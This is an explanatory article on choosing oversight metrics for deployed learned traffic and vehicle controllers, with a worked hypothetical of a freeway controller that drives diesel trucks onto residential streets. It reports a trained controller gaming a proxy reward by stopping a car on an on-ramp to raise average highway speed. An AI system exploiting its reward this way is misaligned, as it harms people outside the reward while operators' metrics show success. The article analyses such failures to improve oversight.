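# Monitoring deployed learned control systems: choosing metrics that reveal unintended side effects

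## What a learned controller optimises and what its operator watches

A learned controller is software that controls a physical or traffic system using a rule that a computer fitted to data or found by trial and error. In a conventional control system, an engineer writes the rule by hand, such as "turn on the furnace below 19 degrees". For a learned controller, the engineer writes a scoring formula, and a training program searches for a rule that earns a high score, which engineers call the *reward*. A rule can earn a high reward and still harm people or things that the formula leaves out, so the operator must also choose other measurements to monitor.

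Learned controllers already do a lot of everyday work. The best known drive robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver on board. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reached 14 cities when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021 to decide which driver to send to which passenger. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) cites Google's data centres, where the predictions of trained models adjust the plant's set-points (target values, such as the temperature of cooling water). Near Nashville, Tennessee, a learned controller sets the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24.

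### Observation, action, reward

The Nashville system is a useful example because *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Electronic signs hang from 67 gantries over the road, and each gantry has its own controller. Every 30 seconds the controller receives an *observation* of five numbers: the average speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the detector) at a nearby radar sensor, the same two readings for the next gantry upstream, and the speed limit just selected for the next gantry downstream. Its *action* is to post a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour.

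The reward at each step is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$r = w_a r_a + w_s r_s + w_m r_m$$

The adaptability term $r_a$ penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term $r_s$ favours limits that step down smoothly ahead of the tail of a queue, and the mobility term $r_m$ favours high limits when traffic allows them. The designers set the weights $w$. Training then searches for a *policy* (a rule that maps observations to actions) that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, a reward counts for more the sooner it arrives.

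Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in a traffic simulator, with eight controllers on a seven-mile stretch, and assumed that only 5% of drivers obey the signs. They then deployed the same policy on all 67 gantries and added hand-written rules to constrain its output, including one that forbids a drop of more than 10 mph from one sign to the next. On gantries with the ordinary 70 mph maximum, the signs displayed the policy's choice unaltered about 98% of the time over the first six months. Across all gantries, the figure was lower, at 81% westbound and 87% eastbound, mostly because some stretches have lower legal maximums. The operator has to watch the policy and the rules together, because drivers encounter their combined output.

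The safety term scores the pattern of posted limits because a smooth pattern is expected to prevent crashes. It does not count crashes, so someone has to count them separately.

### The operator's metrics

A *performance metric* is a quantity that forms part of the reward or that engineers use to tune the controller, such as the smoothness of the step-down towards a queue on Interstate 24. An *oversight metric* is a quantity that the operator or an outside body watches but that is not part of the reward, such as the crash rate on the same road. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to list both kinds and to explain why each oversight metric is left out of the reward and why it needs watching.

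The boundary between these types of metric depends on how they are used. If engineers start adjusting a controller to reduce complaints, complaints become a performance metric. A drop in complaints is then weaker evidence of improvement than before, because the adjustment may have lowered the count without fixing the cause. Operators can also tie a metric to a threshold and a specific safety claim, which makes it a safety performance indicator.

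Crashes are a *lagging indicator*, a count of harm that has already happened. The US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports that the crash rate on the Nashville corridor fell by 14%. Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported a 26% fall, based on preliminary data. The later evaluation covers about eighteen months after launch, but it dates the launch to June 2023, more than eight months before the learned policy replaced a hand-written one. Even the 14% therefore probably does not measure the effect of the learned controller alone. Lagging indicators are worth counting because the harm is real, but the counts often arrive late and mix causes.

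A *leading indicator* is a measure that should change before harm occurs. Near misses are the usual example. The Nashville researchers had another, which was how often drivers got a correct warning of slow traffic ahead. They got one 88.6% of the time, and false warnings 1.6% of the time. This measure is useful as a leading indicator only if drivers who get a warning slow down and so avoid crashes.

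A count also needs to be divided by an *exposure*, such as miles, hours or encounters, to get a rate. The choice of exposure affects how large a change appears. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives figures from California's regulator. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, while its miles rose 18% and its rides fell 3%. The collision rate therefore fell by about 41% per mile and about 29% per ride.

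A *side effect* is a change that the controller causes but its designers did not intend and its reward does not count. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, California, where route-planning software recommended a short cut that could not carry the extra traffic. Drivers took it and congested the suburban roads.

### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a controller and the world act on each other, which makes side effects easier to classify.

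In *control feedback*, a controller acts on what it observes. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. It applies the same rule as the reading changes from minute to minute.

In *behaviour feedback*, data changes the policy itself. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) gives the example of a smart thermostat that goes through its stored temperature readings and starts heating more aggressively in winter. Some controllers update their policies automatically while they run. The same feedback occurs more slowly when engineers retrain a model on its operating records and install the new version.

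*Exogenous feedback* occurs when the surroundings change in response to the controller. The people in the house dress differently because the rooms are warmer. Other appliances may draw more power in the heat, raising the electricity bill. These changes can in turn alter the temperature that the thermostat reads. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) suggests that enough such thermostats could change the electrical load of whole towns and regions.

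Control feedback and behaviour feedback both pass through the controller's own data, but exogenous feedback often does not. Each Nashville gantry, for example, receives five numbers, none of which measures traffic on parallel roads. Suppose that the posted limits made the freeway unattractive to one group of drivers, as a freeway controller that drives diesel vehicles away would, and that this group moved to a parallel road. The freeway sensors would register lower occupancy and higher speeds, which permit the higher limits that the mobility term rewards. Every log entry would be accurate, but the controller would appear to be succeeding because the log would omit the displaced traffic.

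Slow reactions to a controller are also hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy on a simulation of two hours of traffic, which is too short to include a commuter who gives up on a road after a bad month. When a slow reaction does eventually show up in sensor data, it looks like ordinary drift. Behdin and colleagues distinguish changes caused by the controller's own actions from those with outside causes, such as seasons, ageing hardware and new regulations. The distinction is sound in theory, but a record of speeds and occupancies contains the same numbers in either case.

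Gilbert and colleagues accept that designers could, in principle, widen the observation and lengthen the planning period until the outside reactions fall within them. They doubt that this is possible in practice, and call exogenous feedback "fundamentally unavoidable". That seems too strong for effects somebody has already thought of, since a designer can often add a sensor and a penalty, but it is much more convincing for effects nobody has thought of.

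### What the reward leaves out

The central difficulty is that training compares policies only by the reward they earn. If two policies earn equal reward but one sends twice as many lorries past a school, training does not favour either one. If the policy with more lorries earns slightly more reward, training will favour it, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Better optimisation does not help and can make things worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find the slightly higher-scoring policy.

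Performance metrics also can't reveal a side effect that the reward leaves out, because by definition they leave it out too. An oversight metric could detect it, but only if someone chose to measure the right quantity. The key indicators in the federal summary of the Nashville project are crashes and their severity, delays, incident management, costs and benefits, and feedback from users and operators. This list is broader than the reward and sensible for a road authority, but it doesn't include exhaust, noise or traffic on neighbouring streets.

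Starting to measure a quantity after launch is only a partial remedy, because the operator then has no *baseline*, a record of conditions without the controller, for comparison. The US Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026), which draws on the same project, advises checking data quality before collecting the baseline and reports that even rudimentary dashboards proved highly valuable for monitoring. Both lessons concern quantities that the project had decided to record.

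Side effects also tend to fall on people who are not the operator's customers and have no account through which to object. The Center for Human-Compatible AI gives the example of a driverless car with sensors that cover only the road surface. This simplifies the designers' problem but leaves pedestrians to keep themselves safe. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues describe a car that plans only a moment ahead and learns to brake hard just before each stop sign. Its brakes wear out faster, which the owner will notice in the repair bills. The drivers behind it start to react defensively, which may make the road less safe without appearing in the car's records.

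There can be many such bystanders. Vanderbilt University (2023) reported on a five-day test in late 2022 in which researchers put an AI cruise control into 100 cars to smooth freeway traffic. In the preliminary results, a single equipped car could influence the speed and driving behaviour of up to 20 cars around it. A survey of the people in the equipped cars would therefore have missed most of the people the system affected.

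Waymo's cars drive many miles empty in full commercial service. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of the 33.3 million miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 16 million miles, had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. The figure is public because a regulator collects it. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including a fleet that has grown ahead of demand and cars moving into position for new service areas, but says the data are not enough to determine which is right. It is therefore unknown whether the driving software plays any part. Passenger complaints cannot cover these miles, even though the cars still share the road with other people.

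### Retraining

The controller often changes, as well as the world around it. Behdin and colleagues describe the usual practice as train-then-fix, in which engineers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it when performance falls below an acceptable level. The Nashville team trained its policy in a simulator in roughly this way and deploys changes to it as software releases. The team had put out 16 releases by December 2024, some of which refined the speed-limit algorithm. Before each release, the new version runs for about a month on live traffic data in a test environment, where the researchers monitor its behaviour. Lyft's system instead keeps updating its estimates from the outcomes of its own matches while in service.

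Under train-then-fix, operators normally retrain a controller when a performance metric drops, so one whose side effects worsen while its reward holds steady will never trigger retraining. When they do retrain, the old policy has partly shaped the new data. If some drivers have stopped using the road, for example, their trips are missing from the records, and the next version will be fitted only to the remaining traffic. The Center for Human-Compatible AI notes that the policy's parameters, stored data and environment are so entangled that the cause of a failure or a success is hard to trace.

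Metrics can also become unreliable when the controller is updated. Suppose an operator of driverless cars has found that hard braking tends to precede collisions and has set an alarm on it. A retrained version brakes gently but pulls out into gaps that are slightly too small. The alarm doesn't go off, because the link between hard braking and collisions depended on how the old policy drove. Lagging indicators have a related weakness. A year's crash count may combine several versions of the software, which can hide a bad version that ran for six weeks. At a minimum, the operator needs to record which version was running when each event occurred and check after each update whether the old thresholds still indicate the same risks.

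Behdin and colleagues want more controllers to keep learning after deployment. They consider the objection that a frozen policy is safer because testers can catalogue its failures in advance, and reply that the world still changes around it, so it either degrades or needs human intervention. The reply is reasonable, but a learning policy is still harder to oversee, because the operator must track changes in the policy as well as in the world. Behdin and colleagues accept that a policy that learns continuously must also be evaluated continuously. They recommend monitoring performance, safety limits and shifts in the data, with a fallback policy ready.

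Lyft has used switchback experiments, in which the operator alternates between two policies in live service and compares the results. The method is good at catching effects that appear and fade within the period when one policy is running. But a driver who has quit the service is missing under both policies, so the comparison will not show that loss.

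## A worked example: a freeway controller that drives diesel vehicles away

The diesel case comes from an appendix to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, in which Gilbert and colleagues invent a deployment of a traffic controller and write its history in six dated entries. Real trials of traffic-smoothing cars have taken place, but this story does not come from any of them, so it illustrates a mechanism and is not evidence that the harm occurs. But the invented history is unusually complete, and includes the reward formula, the metrics and the decisions officials made when the readings changed.

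The example is written as a *Reward Report*, a document in which designers state what a system optimises, what else its operator monitors and whom the system might affect. They update the report for as long as the system runs.

The software in this example is real. *Flow* (2017) introduced a framework for simulating roads shared by human drivers and a few automated cars. With only 5–10% of the cars automated, its learned controllers improved system-level velocity, roughly the average speed of all the simulated traffic, by at least 40% over human driving.

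### The reward

In the example, the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) runs the controller at the exit from State Route 24 to Telegraph Avenue, where Oakland meets Berkeley. Automated cars nearing the exit subscribe to the controller over the mobile network. The controller receives each car's lane and speed, the speeds of the vehicles directly ahead and behind, and the time gaps to them. It sends back a recommended acceleration. The subscribed cars should absorb the stop-and-go waves that form around the exit.

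The reward at time $t$ is

$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha \sum_i \max[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0]$$

Here $v(t)$ is the speed of the traffic as a whole and $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed, 25 metres per second (about 55 mph). The *headway* $h_i(t)$ is the gap in seconds between automated car $i$ and the vehicle ahead. The formula penalises headways below $h_{\max}$, which is 1 second, and the weight $\alpha$ is 0.1.

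The constant at the front of the formula is the same for every action at a given moment. In training it still rewards avoiding collisions, because a collision ends the simulated run and the policy stops collecting the constant. Traffic continues after a collision on a real road, so after launch no term in the formula accounts for crashes.

Suppose that traffic moves at 20 m/s and one automated car has a headway of 0.6 seconds:

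$$25 - |25 - 20| - 0.1 \times (1 - 0.6) = 25 - 5 - 0.04 = 19.96$$

Now suppose that the trucks stop using the exit, the remaining traffic speeds up to 24 m/s and no headway is short:

$$25 - |25 - 24| - 0 = 24$$

Nearly all of the gain comes from speed. The penalty for following too closely is at most 0.1 per automated car, so one extra metre per second offsets the penalty for ten cars with no gap. No term depends on where the trucks went, so the reward is 24 whether they moved to another freeway or to a residential street.

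The formula resembles one used in published research. *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023) uses the same kind of headway penalty, also with a limit of 1, for automated cars on a simulated highway merge.

### Why the trucks might leave

Gilbert and colleagues don't explain why their controller slows traffic around diesel vehicles. The controller is unlikely to have learned in training that driving trucks away increases its reward. The simulated road is a single stretch of freeway with one exit, so trucks have no other route to take. The discount factor of 0.999 per 0.2-second step also halves the weight of a reward after a little over two minutes, so the effect of a driver changing route a week later would count for almost nothing.

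More likely, the policy handles heavy vehicles badly. The simulator's human drivers follow a standard car-following formula, with settings that match typical traffic, and few of them may have accelerated like a loaded truck. Gilbert and colleagues list heavy vehicles with unusual acceleration among the road users who might get unequal access. If so, the controller drives trucks away by accident, and the higher reward once they leave removes the incentive to correct this.

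In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe a related failure that did arise in training, also in a Flow simulation. They rewarded a controller for average speed, although the real aim was to cut total commuting time. In ordinary driving, higher speeds mean shorter commutes. But the trained controller stopped an automated car on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic moving fast while the cars behind it waited. Total commuting time could reveal this problem because the waiting cars were still in the simulation, but neither measure counts a truck that leaves for another street.

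The diversion is plausible. *Learning to Influence Vehicles' Routing in Mixed-Autonomy Networks* (2023) proposes deliberately changing drivers' routes with a policy that controls only the headways of automated cars. But its simulator assumes that route choices depend on headways, so its results don't show how strongly real truck drivers would react.

### The metrics at launch

Caltrans has six oversight metrics besides the reward. Gilbert and colleagues don't report values for them, but the definitions suggest which way each would change if trucks left the freeway.

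| Metric | Good direction | Likely change if trucks leave |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput (vehicles leaving the controlled stretch per hour) | Up | Down, or flat if cars fill the space |
| Congestion (vehicles per metre of road) | Down | Down |
| Average speed | Up | Up |
| Average time in the stretch | Down | Down |
| Longest time any vehicle spends in the stretch | Down | Up while trucks crawl through, then down |
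| Length of a simulated run before a collision | Up | None, because it exists only in simulation |

Most of these readings would eventually look like improvements. Average speed is hardly an oversight metric, since the main term of the reward already includes it. Throughput could give a warning, but a total for all vehicles would not show that cars had replaced trucks. The longest time any vehicle spent in the stretch might have given an earlier warning, while the trucks were still queuing, though a single broken-down car would also raise it.

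All six metrics cover only the controlled stretch. But when Gilbert and colleagues state the system's purpose, they cite the app-driven traffic in Los Gatos and suggest that the controller could relieve the same problem on residential streets near the exit. The imaginary designers had therefore thought of traffic on residential streets, but only as a problem they might solve, and they chose no metric for it. This omission is harder to excuse than failing to measure a side effect that nobody could have foreseen.

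### From version 0.1 to version 0.6

Version 0.1 of the document, from October 2020, describes a system that exists only in simulation. In version 0.2, Caltrans starts the controller on the real road on 1 January 2021. The agency agrees to meet the public works departments of Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks and to retrain the model after each meeting.

By version 0.3, on 14 February, the average reward on the road is lower than the simulation predicted, which prompts a technical review. The engineers consider changing the settings of the simulated drivers, but conclude from 2019 data that these represent local traffic well. The settings may be accurate on average and still describe trucks poorly. The engineers decide instead that the 500-metre simulated stretch is too short for typical driving patterns to develop, so they lengthen it to 800 metres, retrain the policy and redeploy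 it.

In version 0.4, on 1 April, Caltrans reports "behavior throttling" around diesel vehicles within 800 metres of the exit. Gilbert and colleagues define this as lower throughput and higher congestion for those vehicles, and say that every earlier version of the controller had the same fault. The officials add diesel throughput and diesel congestion to the oversight metrics. They do not change the reward or the training environment, because accidents and driver complaints have not risen.

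Six weeks later, in version 0.5, the officials note a significant decline in both diesel metrics. They make no other substantial changes.

On 12 June, about two weeks before the next regular meeting, the two cities call an emergency meeting. More and more diesel vehicles are driving through residential areas near Emeryville, a city west of the exit, and complaints from residents have risen quickly. The residents report slightly more air pollution and much more noise. Caltrans rereads the earlier entries and concludes that the throttling has been discouraging diesel drivers from using the exit. Version 0.6 sets up a Diesel Vehicle Taskforce, which must recommend changes by the second regular meeting after the emergency one, about eight weeks away.

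Ten weeks after Caltrans reported the throttling, no fix is in place. One proposal is to retrain the controller to behave properly around diesel vehicles. The other is a city ordinance limiting diesel traffic on Emeryville's residential streets. The ordinance would probably reduce the complaints, but the controller would still slow trucks at the exit, and their drivers would have lost the residential streets as an alternative.

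### Why the new metrics led to no action

The diesel metrics worked as oversight metrics should, changing about four weeks before the emergency meeting. The officials saw the change and did nothing, although in February they had reviewed, retrained and redeployed the system when the reward fell short.

One reason for the difference is that the engineers had a predicted value for the reward but none for the diesel metrics. The review rules also prioritize collisions and near misses. A shift in an oversight metric "may" prompt a new report if Caltrans considers it pressing or significant, but the agencies have not yet agreed on what "significant" means. The May entry describes the decline as "significant", but no rule requires anyone to act on it. The June entry refers to reducing the throttling "beneath the desired threshold", but no entry gives a figure for that threshold.

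Gilbert and colleagues ask designers in their earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, to show that spillover effects will stay below set thresholds. The fictional Caltrans in their example has thresholds for its key performance metrics, and in version 0.6 the system still meets them.

The officials could also have mistaken the May readings for good news. In April, the complaint was that the controller raised diesel congestion. By May, diesel congestion had fallen, as it would have after a repair, but nobody had repaired the controller.

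Throughput helps distinguish the two explanations because it equals the number of vehicles per kilometre multiplied by their speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 diesel vehicles pass each hour at 72 km/h, which puts 1.25 of them on each kilometre of road. If a better controller lets them all travel at 86 km/h, the density drops to about 1.05. If half of them stay away and the rest travel at 86 km/h, it drops to about 0.52. Congestion falls in both cases, but throughput falls only when vehicles stay away. The officials had both the congestion and throughput figures in May, and the fall in throughput should have prompted them to find out where the missing diesel vehicles were.

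They would still have had trouble judging the size of the decline. Caltrans began tracking diesel vehicles separately in April, three months after the controller started running. The official baseline is the average traffic conditions around the exit before launch, with no separate figure for diesel vehicles and no data on the surrounding streets.

The April decision also relied on evidence unlikely to reveal this harm. Noise and exhaust do not raise the accident count. The complaints the officials checked came from drivers, and a truck driver who finds the exit slow can take another road instead of complaining, perhaps without knowing that a controller exists. The harmed residents lived outside the controlled stretch. Only Oakland and Berkeley had an agreed right to contest the system's performance, so people in Emeryville had to complain to the public works departments of these two neighbouring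 cities.

Gilbert and colleagues argue in the white paper that the operator of a large automated fleet in effect decides which unspecified harms the public should bear. The officials made such a decision in April, probably without realising it. They were waiting for complaints from drivers while the harm was shifting to people who weren't on the road.

### The metric that would have shown it earlier

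A count of trucks on nearby residential streets would have shown the problem sooner. Caltrans could not have gotten this count from its existing data, which come from cameras, radar and lidar on the subscribed cars. It would have needed roadside counters in Emeryville that distinguish trucks from cars. These counters would not identify every diesel engine, but a count of heavy vehicles would probably have been close enough.

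The counters would also have had to start before 1 January 2021 and run long enough to capture ordinary week-to-week variation. Counters that started in April could have caught a later rise but not the trucks that had already moved. Counts from similar streets farther from the exit would have helped to rule out other causes, such as a new warehouse. Caltrans and the cities, including Emeryville, would have had to agree in advance on how many trucks would require a response and what that response would be. Without that agreement, officials could have merely noted the street count at a meeting, as they did with the diesel metrics.

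With the counters in place, officials at the May meeting could have compared the falling count at the exit with the rising count in Emeryville. They might have seen the pattern months earlier, since the throttling began with the first version. Matching changes would not prove that the same trucks had moved, but switching the controller off for a few weeks would be a fair test. In the story, Caltrans finds the cause by rereading its own changelog, which is easier in fiction because the writers already know the answer. On their project's website, Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about how well Reward Reports would apply to different systems.

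One can fairly defend the list of metrics at launch by saying that the right choice is obvious only in hindsight. Gilbert and colleagues also name buses, motorcycles, bicycles and homeless pedestrians as road users whom the controller might serve badly, and an operator can't put counters on every street for every group. That defence is much weaker for the meeting on 1 April, because by then the officials knew which vehicles the controller was slowing and where, and they could have used a map to make a short list of streets to watch.

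## How operators derive metrics from hazards and affected people

The hypothetical Caltrans officials needed a count of trucks on residential streets, but nobody had thought to set one up. An operator can look for such metrics before launch by starting from its safety claims, the assumptions behind the system's design, or the people the system's reward leaves out. These approaches overlap, but each yields some metrics that the others don't.

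### Starting from the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It is usually laid out as a tree. The top claim might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe in San Francisco. Narrower claims support it, for example that the car detects pedestrians and that it yields to emergency vehicles. Test results or field data support these narrower claims.

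UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, attaches safety performance indicators (SPIs) to such claims. As *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains, each SPI belongs to a specific claim and has a threshold. If the measured value breaches the threshold, the claim no longer holds. An ordinary performance figure, such as the average wait for a taxi, can get worse without contradicting any of the operator's safety claims.

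An SPI can therefore fail when nobody has been hurt. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a car can always brake because a backup computer takes over when the main one crashes. The engineers assumed that the main computer would crash once a year and that the backup would fail to take over once in every 1,000 crashes, so each car would lose its brakes about once in 1,000 years. In service, the main computer crashes every day. The backup has worked each time so far, so passengers have noticed nothing and there have been no accidents. But at the assumed backup failure rate, each car would now lose its brakes about once every three years. An SPI that tracks how often the main computer crashes would reveal this within days.

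A long run without a breach is harder to interpret than a breach. It should strengthen confidence in the claim, but in a safety case argued in words, an SPI can only refute the claim or leave it unchanged. *A Subjective Logic-based method* proposes a way to calculate how much confidence should rise or fall as readings come in. In any such calculation, a run without a breach is evidence for the claim only if the SPI would have been breached had the claim been false.

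That condition is hard to meet when the car cannot detect its own errors. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The safety engineers want to know how often the car fails to detect such pedestrians, but the car has no record of the people it missed. The engineers who built the detector may therefore propose a proxy, such as the disagreement among several neural networks processing the same scene. They can also track conditions that affect detection, such as weather, time of day and the car's speed.

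The proxy can also miss errors that all the networks share. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that if few people in the training data wore yellow, the system might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. Several networks trained on the same data could then agree that nobody was there, and the disagreement score would stay low. Occasional checks by people, who watch recorded video and count the pedestrians the car missed, would be slower but could catch these errors.

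### Starting from assumptions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, starts from the designers' assumptions. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) reviews decades of attempts to find general warning signs, such as maintenance backlogs or small leaks, that would work across an industry. She finds little progress and recommends indicators specific to each system. A Flight Safety Foundation (2018) presentation of her approach explains that accidents happen when an assumption was wrong from the start or became wrong later, so the operator should list the assumptions and watch for signs that they are failing.

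The list comes from a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as human and automatic controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask how it could cause a hazard if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon, and what could cause each of those failures. They use the answers to identify the assumptions that the system's safety depends on. The *STPA Handbook* has a chapter on turning the results into leading indicators.

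For example, the Nashville speed-limit controller was trained in a simulation that assumed 5% of drivers obey the signs. The matching indicator is the share of real drivers who keep to the posted limit. If a police campaign raised that share to 30%, traffic would react to the signs much more strongly than it did in training, and a lower limit might slow vehicles far more than it did in the simulator. No performance metric would raise an alarm, and a road authority would normally welcome the higher compliance. Engineers who track the indicator would know to retest the controller before anything goes wrong.

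In the diesel case, an indicator that compared the acceleration of real trucks with that of the simulated vehicles would have given the engineers a reason to look at trucks before any left the freeway.

Any design rests on more assumptions than an operator can monitor, so someone has to choose which ones to monitor. Engineers often rank assumptions by how likely they are to fail, but Leveson distrusts those estimates. For the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, the assumed likelihood was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. An operator that had relied on that estimate would probably not have monitored the batteries.

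Leveson also insists that someone must act on the readings. A 1982 audit of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, noted most of the practices that led directly to the 1984 gas release, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them. When the plant turned off the unit that refrigerated the chemical, someone also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, which removed the early warning.

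### Starting from the people the reward leaves out

Safety cases and hazard analyses depend on how they define harm. Koopman and Widen compare the definitions in the main standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people. UL 4600 also includes damage to property, the environment and animals. Koopman and Widen would add "negative societal externalities", which are harmful effects on the public, such as the delay when a stopped robotaxi blocks a fire engine. An engineer using the ISO 26262 definition would have no reason to write a safety-case claim about trucks on residential streets.

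An operator can avoid some of these gaps by first listing everyone the controller might affect, what each could lose, and who would have a record of the loss. Most of the examples below come from Koopman and Widen's account of robotaxis.

| Affected person | Possible loss | Where a record might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Patient waiting for an ambulance | Minutes of delay | Dispatch logs and crew reports |
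| Driver behind a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason | A rear-end crash | The robotaxi's log; police and insurance reports |
| Resident of a district where companies test new software | A larger share of the incidents | Incident reports, if they include locations |
| Bus passenger in a city where robotaxis take riders from transit | Fewer buses as fare income falls | The transit agency's ridership and budget figures |
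| Pedestrian who stops using a crossing because the cars frighten them | A longer walk, or a trip not made | Probably nowhere |

Whether a metric is possible often depends on the records in the last column. Most of these belong to someone other than the operator, so the operator has to negotiate access before launch if it wants a baseline. Where there is no record, the operator has to create one, for instance by counting pedestrians at the crossing. Some records also lack necessary detail. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that crash locations were redacted as trade secrets from companies' crash reports to the US government, so outsiders could not use the reports to compare districts.

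### One claim as a full specification

A claim such as "the vehicle yields to emergency vehicles" is too vague to test. The table restates it as a metric an operator could compute. The numbers are invented, and a real operator would have to justify each one.

| Field | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robotaxi gets out of the way of an emergency vehicle on a call and stays out of the way until it has passed |
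| Encounter | An emergency vehicle with lights or siren on comes within 150 metres of a robotaxi and needs road space that the robotaxi occupies or is about to enter |
| Failure | The emergency vehicle has to stop or swerve because of the robotaxi, or the two collide |
| Exposure | Number of encounters |
| Data source | GPS logs from emergency vehicles matched with robotaxi positions; video from both vehicles; crew reports |
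| Subgroups | Approach from behind, crossing at a junction, or work at an emergency scene; robotaxi moving or stopped; district; software version |
| Threshold | More than 2 failures per 1,000 encounters in any three months; separately, any collision or any stop longer than 30 seconds |
| Owner | A named safety officer outside the team that writes the driving software, with power to suspend service |
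| Required action | After a collision or long stop: save the logs, inform the emergency service within 24 hours and finish a review within a week. After a breach of the rate: treat the claim as false, suspend service in the affected districts and resume only when a corrected version has passed a test |

The definition of failure does not depend on who had the right of way. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck crossing on red with its lights and siren on. Under a definition based on traffic signals, the robotaxi could have been excused, although road rules required it to yield. The definition also covers a robotaxi that has stopped in its lane because its software cannot handle the situation. Stopping may lower the car's own crash risk while blocking an ambulance. For such cases, Koopman and Widen suggest a simple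 rule that the robotaxi leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with active lights or siren is nearby, whatever collision risk its software estimates.

Encounters with ambulances are a better measure of exposure than miles driven. If the fleet expands into quiet suburbs and doubles its mileage while meeting the same number of ambulances, the failure rate per mile halves even though the cars yield no better.

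The count of encounters also has to come from outside the car. Suppose robotaxis have 1,000 encounters and detect the siren in 900 of them. They fail to yield in 9 of those 900, so a log based on detected sirens gives a failure rate of 1%. In the 100 encounters where they don't detect the siren, they fail to yield 60 times, so the true rate is 69 in 1,000, or 6.9%. The log omits those 60 failures because the fault that caused them also prevented the cars from recording the encounters. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report by the British research company TRL for the UK Department for Transport, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) expect most monitoring data to come from the vehicle but also want police and public reports, because a vehicle may not detect some safety-relevant events.

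Each subgroup could reveal a problem that the average hides. Robotaxis might yield well to a siren behind them but badly to one crossing ahead. District matters because emergency calls cluster. The San Francisco Fire Department had reported 74 cases of robotaxi interference, 11 of them around the small and disadvantaged Tenderloin district.

The rate threshold needs a comparison with human drivers, who also block ambulances. Cameras on the emergency vehicles could provide this comparison because they record how every driver reacts. Perren and colleagues describe two ways to set thresholds. A manufacturer can tailor them to its own vehicles and streets, but this makes it harder for the public to compare companies. A regulator can set common thresholds, but small differences in operating conditions may change the risk a great deal. They suggest starting with the manufacturers' thresholds and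 moving to common ones as data accumulate. How many encounters are needed to distinguish a breach from chance is a separate statistical question.

A company that sets its own threshold can also loosen it, as happened with the alarm at Bhopal. The safety officer should therefore need agreement from someone outside the company, such as the fire department, to change the threshold. Similarly, in Perren and colleagues' scheme, the operator collects the data, the manufacturer is accountable for it, and the regulator compares the results with human driving. The specification also fixes the required action in advance, which the Caltrans officials had not done.

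### What published metric sets leave out

Operators can take some metrics from published guidance. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Metrics and Methods for Assessing Safety Performance* (2021), from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, recommends safety outcomes and predictive metrics for robotaxi and delivery fleets. It is mainly meant to give manufacturers evidence for deciding whether to deploy vehicles, but it also covers monitoring them. The metrics apply to any vehicle design, which makes comparison easier. But they cover only the "dynamic driving task", meaning the moment-to-moment steering, braking and watching of the road. Decisions about where to send cars fall outside that task, so the metrics would not cover the growth in Waymo's empty miles or a loss of bus passengers.

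TRL's set is meant for a regulator. Perren and colleagues use "safety performance indicator" more broadly than UL 4600 does, to mean any safety measure expressed as a rate or a share of driving time. Their lagging indicators are collisions by severity, injuries to passengers, and other hazards that have occurred, such as fires. They also considered 15 leading indicators, from sudden acceleration to how safe passengers feel, and graded each on criteria that included whether data were available, its expected link with accidents and how easily the public could understand it.

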